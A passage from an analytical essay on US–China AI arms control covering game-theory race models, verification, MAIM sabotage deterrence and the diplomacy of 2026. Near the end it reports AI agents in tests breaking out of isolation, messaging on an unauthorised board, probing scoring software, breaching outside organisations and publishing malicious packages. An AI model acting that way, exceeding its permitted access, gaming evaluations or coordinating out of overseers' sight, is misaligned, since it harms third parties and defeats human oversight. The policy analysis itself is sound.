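| 145–155 | €15 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €15 | 117.4 | none | 55% |
| 135–165 | €15 | 112.9 | none | 46% |
| 100–200 | €15 | 77.2 | none | 18% |
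| 100–200 | €10–20 | 79.9 | none | 25% |

Uncertainty about the threshold ended cooperation almost as soon as the range passed the break-even width, while uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. With a range of 145 to 155 chips, the six groups that were not sure of safety still had a 30% to 80% chance of it. With a range of 140 to 160, every group contributed less than the lowest possible threshold. When the students knew the threshold, most pledged what they meant to give, but when it was very uncertain, they made high pledges to encourage the others and then gave less.

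Real governments watch each other for years and may learn more about a danger along the way. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tried to reproduce this with 240 people in Australia. Groups of six played ten rounds and could see what everyone had given. Some groups knew that they needed $120 in total, while others knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a warning that narrowed the range. Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold reached $120, compared with three of the ten that stayed uncertain. Four of ten reached it after a warning that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and seven of ten after a warning that it was between $108 and $132. With so few groups, the difference between three and seven could be chance,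 but the groups that got the narrowest range did give significantly more in the second half.

The two sets of experiments don't establish a single level of precision that negotiators would need. No group succeeded when the range was 140 to 160 chips, about 7% either side of the midpoint, but the Australian groups often succeeded with a range of 10% either side. How much uncertainty cooperation can survive depends on the stakes and on whether players can watch each other's behaviour.

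### A danger line and a treaty limit

These results suggest that governments need to know where a danger begins more than they need to know exactly how much damage it would do. Experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe would kill millions or everyone, but this may be less of an obstacle to cooperation than their shared ignorance of which model would cause it. Nobody knows how much training compute, or how long a time horizon, would make a model able to escape its makers' control.

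In the theory, the break-even width grows with the size of the loss. If each student had stood to lose €100, the width would have been about 105 chips, and the groups facing a range of 100 to 200 should have been able to cooperate. The experiments did not test losses that large. Governments that fear extinction might tolerate much more doubt about the threshold than students who fear losing €15, though they would also give up more by holding back.

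The thresholds in the games also differ from the limits in treaties. The superpowers chose the SALT II ceiling themselves, and a Soviet breach of one delivery vehicle would not have set off a catastrophe. Each side stayed near or below the ceiling partly because it expected the other to respond to a breach. A limit on training compute would work the same way. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when nature's threshold is too uncertain to frighten people into cooperating, negotiators need other incentives, such as the trade restrictions that helped the Montreal Protocol protect the ozone layer. Their games are therefore better evidence that fear of an uncertain catastrophe is a weak basis for restraint than that restraint is impossible.

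The students in these games had no reason to want each other to fail. Holding back gained them only the value of the chips they kept, and the computer showed them what everyone had given. A government that trains a powerful AI model may hope for a lasting advantage over its rival and may hide the attempt, so the games are weak evidence of how it would behave.

### Racing against a rival

Models of technology races include the advantage from winning. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, so a level of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of a disaster that strikes everyone. A team values its own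 success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus "enmity", a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much it minds losing.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1. Team A has a capability of 0.6 and turns out to be the stronger.

- If each team knows only its own capability, the model predicts that A will choose a safety of 0.6 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.4. The chance of disaster is 60%.
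- If both capabilities are public and B's is 0.5, A's safety is the gap divided by the enmity, 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The chance of disaster is 80%.
- If both are public and B's is 0.2, A's safety is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The chance of disaster is 20%.

In the close race, A scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. B could beat that only by cutting its own safety below 0.1, which would make winning worth less than 0.1 to it. Losing is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to B, because A's AI works one time in five and B values A's success half as much as its own. B therefore doesn't try to overtake A, but it could gain by doing so if A were any more careful.

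Whether openness helps on average depends on how much capability counts compared with cutting corners. By the model's formulas, with a maximum capability of 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if the teams know only their own capability and 42% if they also know their rivals'. With a maximum of 2, knowing rivals' capability raises the chance from 19% to 23%. The paper's main conclusion, that more information increases the danger, is therefore too simple. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this for races with little enmity in which capability counts for little. Teams in the model are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own, but no government can choose that.

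In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model,

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two states' scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20.

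When m is low, a state gains little by cutting corners, so even close rivals stay careful. Openness then lowers the risk, because a weak state that would otherwise have gambled learns that it is weak. When m is high, two states that discover they are nearly level both cut corners to get ahead. In the paper's main example, with high enmity, openness becomes more dangerous once m passes about 6. The paper suggests that m is low early in a field's development and rises as success starts to look achievable, as it did for the atomic bomb between 1940 and 1942.

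They also consider a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Both states then take less care, because each benefits less from its own caution. This seems closer to AI, where a laboratory in second place can also lose control of a model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical evidence is weaker than their mathematics. They argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the missile race of the late 1950s by credibly sharing how few ICBMs it had. But the American build-up continued after the estimate of September 1961 showed roughly how few there were. Disclosure in 1958, before the American programmes accelerated, might have done more. The paper's example of a close public race fits their argument better, since the launch of Sputnik made Eisenhower hurry a satellite programme he had treated as a low priority.

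In these models, players are uncertain about a rival's capability but know how much danger a given level of safety leaves, a question on which AI experts disagree. The players also can't make agreements. *The IAEA Solution* describes a model in which they can, with the laggard giving up one kind of technology and the leader sharing other discoveries in return. Knowing who is ahead helps in that model, because the two sides need to know who should share.

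For AI, much depends on m, which nobody has measured. On published tests, the best Chinese models are currently some months behind the American ones. Publishing the scores should calm the race if a small lead in AI soon wears off. But if a small lead brings lasting dominance, both governments have a strong reason to skip safety work when they can see that the gap is only a few months.

### What inspectors see besides compliance

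*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) identifies monitoring as the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show a rival that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes less secure. For example, inspectors who count the missiles at a secret base also learn its location, which would help the rival attack it.

Suppose a rival needs to see at least 60 of every 100 records from a military site to be confident that the site's owner is keeping to an agreed limit, and the owner can release up to 70 without revealing anything damaging. The two can agree on any number from 60 to 70. If the owner could safely release only 40, no level of monitoring would satisfy both, even if both wanted the limit.

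Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine how two features of a technology affect this problem. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. When the two are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is integration, or how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy and in other military work. When it is deeply embedded, inspectors see much more than they came to inspect. The descriptions of silos and biotechnology below follow Daley's account of the theory.

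| Technology | Can an observer tell military from civilian use? | How embedded is it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Easily, because a silo has no civilian use | Hardly at all | Satellites can do most of the checking |
| Biotechnology | With difficulty, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons | Deeply, in medicine and industry | Inspectors need close access and see commercial secrets |
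| AI training clusters | The building is easy to find, but its work is hard to identify | Increasingly, in commerce, research and intelligence | Governments can count large sites but need records from inside to check their use |

Daley puts training clusters between the other two. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic. They argue that a project to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would look very different from civilian AI and would not be integrated with the economy. Verification has worked before under those conditions. They also argue that a government convinced that superintelligence would be decisive should see the danger of a race, and would race only if it expected its rival to do so.

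Their description would fit a separate, state-run project in its own buildings. If superintelligence instead grows out of commercial products, an inspector looking for the dangerous work will have to examine a great deal of ordinary business. Daley's middle position is more convincing for now, and AI seems to be moving towards biotechnology in how integrated it is.

### When better monitoring narrows the room for agreement

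Daley warns that better instruments, which might solve this problem, help spies as well as inspectors. Records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine both with satellite images, job advertisements and data on power use, and store it all until it had better AI to analyse it.

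In the example above, the two sides could agree on any number of records from 60 to 70. Suppose new software lets inspectors manage with 50 records but lets spies extract something damaging from 40. An agreement would then be impossible, even though the inspectors need fewer records than before. If the same software let inspectors manage with 30, an agreement would be possible again. Daley has found a real danger, but only tests of particular systems can show whether the software helps inspectors or spies more.

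Even when an instrument is perfectly understood, someone still has to decide how much doubt to accept. Nancy Gallagher, whose history of the politics of nuclear verification Daley draws on, argues that politicians make that decision and that scientists can only narrow the choice. Her example is cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The technique was possible, but nobody could be sure how well a cheat could use it. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed conditions that favoured the cheat and called the ban unverifiable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity in secret and the consequences of being caught. The rival demands in 1963 for three and seven inspections a year were also judgments about how much doubt to accept.

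Negotiators of a compute limit would have to decide how large an undeclared training run they must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability. The standard may need to be stricter than it was for missiles. If inspectors have a 30% chance of finding any one hidden site, a state that hides 20 silos has less than a 0.1% chance (0.7^20) of keeping them all secret, while a state that hides one training run has a 70% chance. One undeclared model might also matter, although one extra silo would hardly have. Opponents of an agreement could make this argument in good faith, but others could use it to demand more certainty than any system can provide.

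### Showing compliance and nothing else

Some engineers hope to escape the trade-off with monitoring that reveals only whether a state has complied. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical procedure that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The operator of a cluster might use one to prove that no run on its registered chips exceeded 10^26 operations, while keeping the model and the data secret. Similarly, covers on warheads during New START inspections let inspectors count the warheads without seeing their design.

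Daley calls the goal "filterability". The equipment should keep inspectors from seeing what they don't need, so that nobody has to rely on their promise to ignore it, and the inspected side should be able to check what they collected and kept. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unneeded information in six limited tasks, but not in a system that a foreign intelligence service was trying to exploit. Such proofs also cover only the chips that take part, and they can't stop a rival from learning things in other ways. He therefore wants American and Chinese specialists to start testing candidate systems together before their governments harden their positions, with trusted panels publishing how uncertain the results are. This would not remove the politics that Gallagher describes, but it would make it harder for opponents to reopen a technical question whenever an agreement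 came close.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that two governments have to be open to a deal in principle before it is useful to ask how to enforce it. The withdrawals of 1991 support this, since both governments acted without being able to check each other's warheads. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book finds that uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

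## Washington and Beijing on AI risk, 2025–2026

The United States and China have not agreed on any limit to AI development, but in 2026 they began official talks about its risks. Before that, some American writers argued that the two countries could avoid a reckless race without a treaty, because each had reason to fear what the other would do to stop it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains the reasoning. A state that alone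 controlled superintelligence could dominate all the others, so states watch their rivals' AI projects closely. If a state thinks a rival's project is nearing success, it disables the project with a cyberattack or, if necessary, with missiles. Every state expects this, so none tries to dominate.

Under mutual assured destruction, a state strikes back after an attack that nobody could miss. Under MAIM, it has to strike before its rival succeeds, so it must judge from outside how close the rival is. The rival also has to know roughly what would provoke a strike, or it can't avoid provoking one. MAIM requires no treaty, but it may depend more than a treaty does on both sides being able to gauge the danger. A government that doubts its rival's compliance with a treaty can ask for an inspection, whereas under MAIM doubt about a rival's progress may lead to an attack.

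AI Frontiers questions whether spying can show either country enough of the other's progress in AI. Intelligence agencies would mostly watch computing power, chips and data centres, but a better algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with its R1 model, which it had developed for considerably less than American companies spent on theirs. Progress may also come in a burst, faster than spies can report it, and from any of many laboratories at many sites. Like treaty monitoring, spying also yields secrets that help the spying state catch up.

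An example with invented numbers shows how often a state might strike a rival's AI project by mistake. Suppose the rival has a 5% chance of making a bid for superintelligence in any year, and the state's agencies raise the alarm in 90% of the years with a bid and 10% of the years without one. Over 1,000 such years, they would raise about 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 32% of alarms would be real. If the state thinks losing the race would be five times as bad as the consequences of sabotage, it should strike whenever the chance of a real bid is above 20%. It would therefore strike at every alarm, and about two-thirds of its strikes would hit a project that was not a bid for superintelligence.

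Hendrycks and his co-authors foresaw part of this objection. They want states to find ways to tell a destabilising project from a data centre that only serves consumers. They think AI projects are relatively easy to spy on, and they expect AI-assisted verification to help if development later needs fewer chips. AI Frontiers answers that these tools do not exist yet and might arrive too late. The point about espionage is stronger, since AI Frontiers itself calls security at Western laboratories shockingly lax and notes that leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models. But MAIM would then depend on poor security, because a laboratory that protects its models from theft also hides its progress from the rival meant to monitor it.

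### Why racing might defeat itself

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. Katzke and Futerman argue against this kind of proposal in *The Manhattan Trap*, saying that a race to superintelligence would make the disasters it was meant to prevent more likely. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But if both assumptions are true, China would see the danger too and might go to war rather than lose. Both countries would also be tempted to neglect safety, making it more likely that neither would control the result. And if the American government won, it would hold more power than American democracy could check.

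They call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The two differ in what a state gets if it races while its rival holds back. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| What a state does | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 4 | 1 |
| Races, if a lone winner simply gains | 5 | 2 |
| Races, if winning alone risks war or loss of control | 3 | 2 |

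With the scores in the second row, a state does better to race whatever its rival does. With those in the third, it does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Which of these rows a government thinks it is in depends on how dangerous it thinks a victory would be. It cannot learn that by counting chips or models, though monitoring could make it more confident about its rival.

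MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to deter states from seeking sole dominance in AI, while Katzke and Futerman prefer a verified agreement. Both arguments fail if leaders think that being ahead in AI is merely useful, since a state has little reason to bomb a data centre to avoid falling behind commercially.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its AI agents could hack, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its August report on the attack, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring software worked.

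At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training its latest models and disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report, says the agents also probed an Australian government portal.

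Neither government named any of these break-ins in the AI passages of the agreements they announced in September. They had decided in May to hold talks, so the break-ins can't have caused the dialogue, but they may have changed its subject. In May Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, according to Quartz (2026). By late September he also listed autonomous agents that nobody can control as a possible topic, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. The idea of an incident channel became public only after the July attack.

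Bessent later used a different kind of incident to argue for racing. After the November summit, he said that hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

### Two names for one dialogue

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. American and Chinese officials had met once before on the subject, in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Chinese approach to that meeting as part of a wider effort to steady relations, much like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans treated it as a specialised matter of safety and national security. In July 2026, according to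 Quartz, the Chinese wanted technical rather than political talks.

Officials met shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, and the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The two governments then published separate accounts of what their presidents had agreed to. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

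| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. But Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that China "respects the US side's wording", and the Chinese text kept the old name.

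The difference is awkward because Hendrycks and his co-authors, like most specialists, reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. Nobody has built that, so on their definition there has never been an SI incident. Officials on both sides presumably know what the other means. They have more to settle about the word "incident", which neither government has defined. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If the channel covers only threats to national security, it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, in which an American company's agents broke into another American company.

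The United States and the Soviet Union settled a similar question in 1971, when they promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. They had to write down what they would report, but they did not need to count warheads.

The two governments also disagreed about the purpose of the talks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that they must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, called them an important path towards global governance and said the United Nations should have the central role. The Vienna troop talks also began with a dispute over a name, but that dispute was about troop cuts, and as of September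 2026 nobody had proposed cuts for AI.

### November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Of the proposals officials made in 2026, the exchange of testing practices comes closest to a shared measure. It would still be much less than the joint measurements of nuclear tests in 1988, because the two governments could describe their methods to each other and keep every result secret.

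Six days later the Commerce Department issued its rule on the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and three days after that Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit. Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

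The next day, at the White House, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He said the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The announcement was still a change of tone for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win.

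Also on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. This is the only reported result of the year that would limit either government's own use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but also that the technology should not act alone in "major military actions". Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, which the first wording would forbid but the second probably would not.

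Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. An officer who approves a machine's list of 500 targets takes part in the decision but hardly controls it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no military limits. VOA did not find the understanding in any written statement from either side. By contrast, Biden and Xi put their sentence about nuclear weapons in writing in 2024.

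Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations. If he is right, the promise will be hardest to keep in the situations it is meant to cover.

### Up to early December

Military contacts continued after Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on unsafe encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The two militaries were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. Trump and Xi planned to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A broad agreement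 on AI there looked unlikely because the United States had already asked the G20 not to govern the technology.

The table sorts the year's steps. A warning is an arrangement by which one side alerts the other to a danger.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agreement to hold government talks on AI | Talk |
| September | Regular dialogue on risks and benefits | Talk |
| September | Channel for AI incidents | Warning, once the two sides define an incident |
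| 10 November | Plan to exchange testing practices | Talk |
| 16 November | American rule on rented computing power | Limit on a rival, not restraint |
| 19 November | Reported understanding on military decisions | Possible restraint on use, unwritten |
| 20 November | Trump's announcement of "joint guardrails" | Talk |

None of these steps limits how capable a model either country may develop, how much computing power it may use or whether it may release the result. The nearest thing to restraint on development in 2026 came from voluntary company actions, such as OpenAI's pause in September, which a company can end when it likes.

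Political pressure for limits was growing in the United States. On 22 November Wang, one of the three proponents of MAIM and by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning against handing society over to AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, responded by calling for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. Democrats had made gains in that month's elections. Vaynman thinks this kind of domestic change can help arms control, but as of early December neither government had moved toward it.

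### Suspicion on both sides

Some American sceptics hold that Beijing seeks agreements so that it can break them while the United States keeps its word. They can cite Xi's promise to President Obama in September 2015 that China would not hack companies to steal commercial secrets. In 2018, American officials accused China of breaking that promise. Sceptics of the new incident channel can also cite the Chinese defence minister's refusal to take a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. If AI progress invites sabotage, a state also has a strong reason to understate its progress, and AI Frontiers predicts that China will do so.

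Most of this is an argument for verification, and the Soviet record on biological weapons supports it. The sceptics' case is strong against an unverified limit on training runs, because one hidden run could matter. It is weaker against the steps of 2026, because a government can abuse an incident channel mainly by staying silent, and the victims of a break-in would often notice it anyway. It is stronger against the unwritten military understanding, because an outsider who sees a missile strike cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

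Chinese commentators suspect the opposite, that American warnings about AI are a way to hold China back. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected tighter controls to follow. After Shenzhen, Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, put it more mildly in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly with Beijing while keeping its technological advantage.

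Bessent's own statements support Cui's description, but the warnings may still be sincere. American models carried out most of the break-ins that alarmed Americans in 2026, and a government that had invented the danger to contain China would hardly have chosen those examples. The desire to contain China and the fear of AI can both be genuine, as similar motives probably were in the Baruch Plan.

### Why neither side has limited development

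The lack of a shared measure explains little of what happened in 2026. Unlike the two alliances in Vienna, Washington and Beijing have not publicly proposed a ceiling, so a dispute over figures could not have blocked one. Officials may have held back because they did not know what to measure. But the two governments have also not taken steps that require no measurement, such as defining an incident or putting the military understanding in writing.

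Washington and Beijing both worry about AI that escapes human control and about terrorists who obtain it. A similar fear of third parties prompted the nuclear withdrawals of 1991, and the equivalent for AI would be to keep the most capable models private. American companies already do this with most of theirs, while Chinese companies publish theirs. Roytburg (2026) observes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing uses open models to win friends abroad. This step would best serve Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, but China would therefore give up much more than the United States by taking it. Beijing has little reason to take it while Washington is tightening the supply of chips.

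The evidence is strongest for the expected gain from leading. At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins." He wanted to keep data centres at home and was content to sell China only older chips, or none. Bessent said competition would not affect the military understanding, which implies that the understanding would not affect competition either. China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy, which Bessent attributes to its effort to build its own supply.

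If Trump meant his slogan literally, Katzke and Futerman's argument would imply that China could not safely let him win. His policies suggest that he means something closer to industrial leadership, where the loser survives and tries again. On that view, winning alone is worth five rather than three in the example above, and holding back makes no sense. A serious accident could change the estimate in both capitals, but the break-ins of 2026 mostly hit American companies and government sites, so Beijing could observe them without being the main target.
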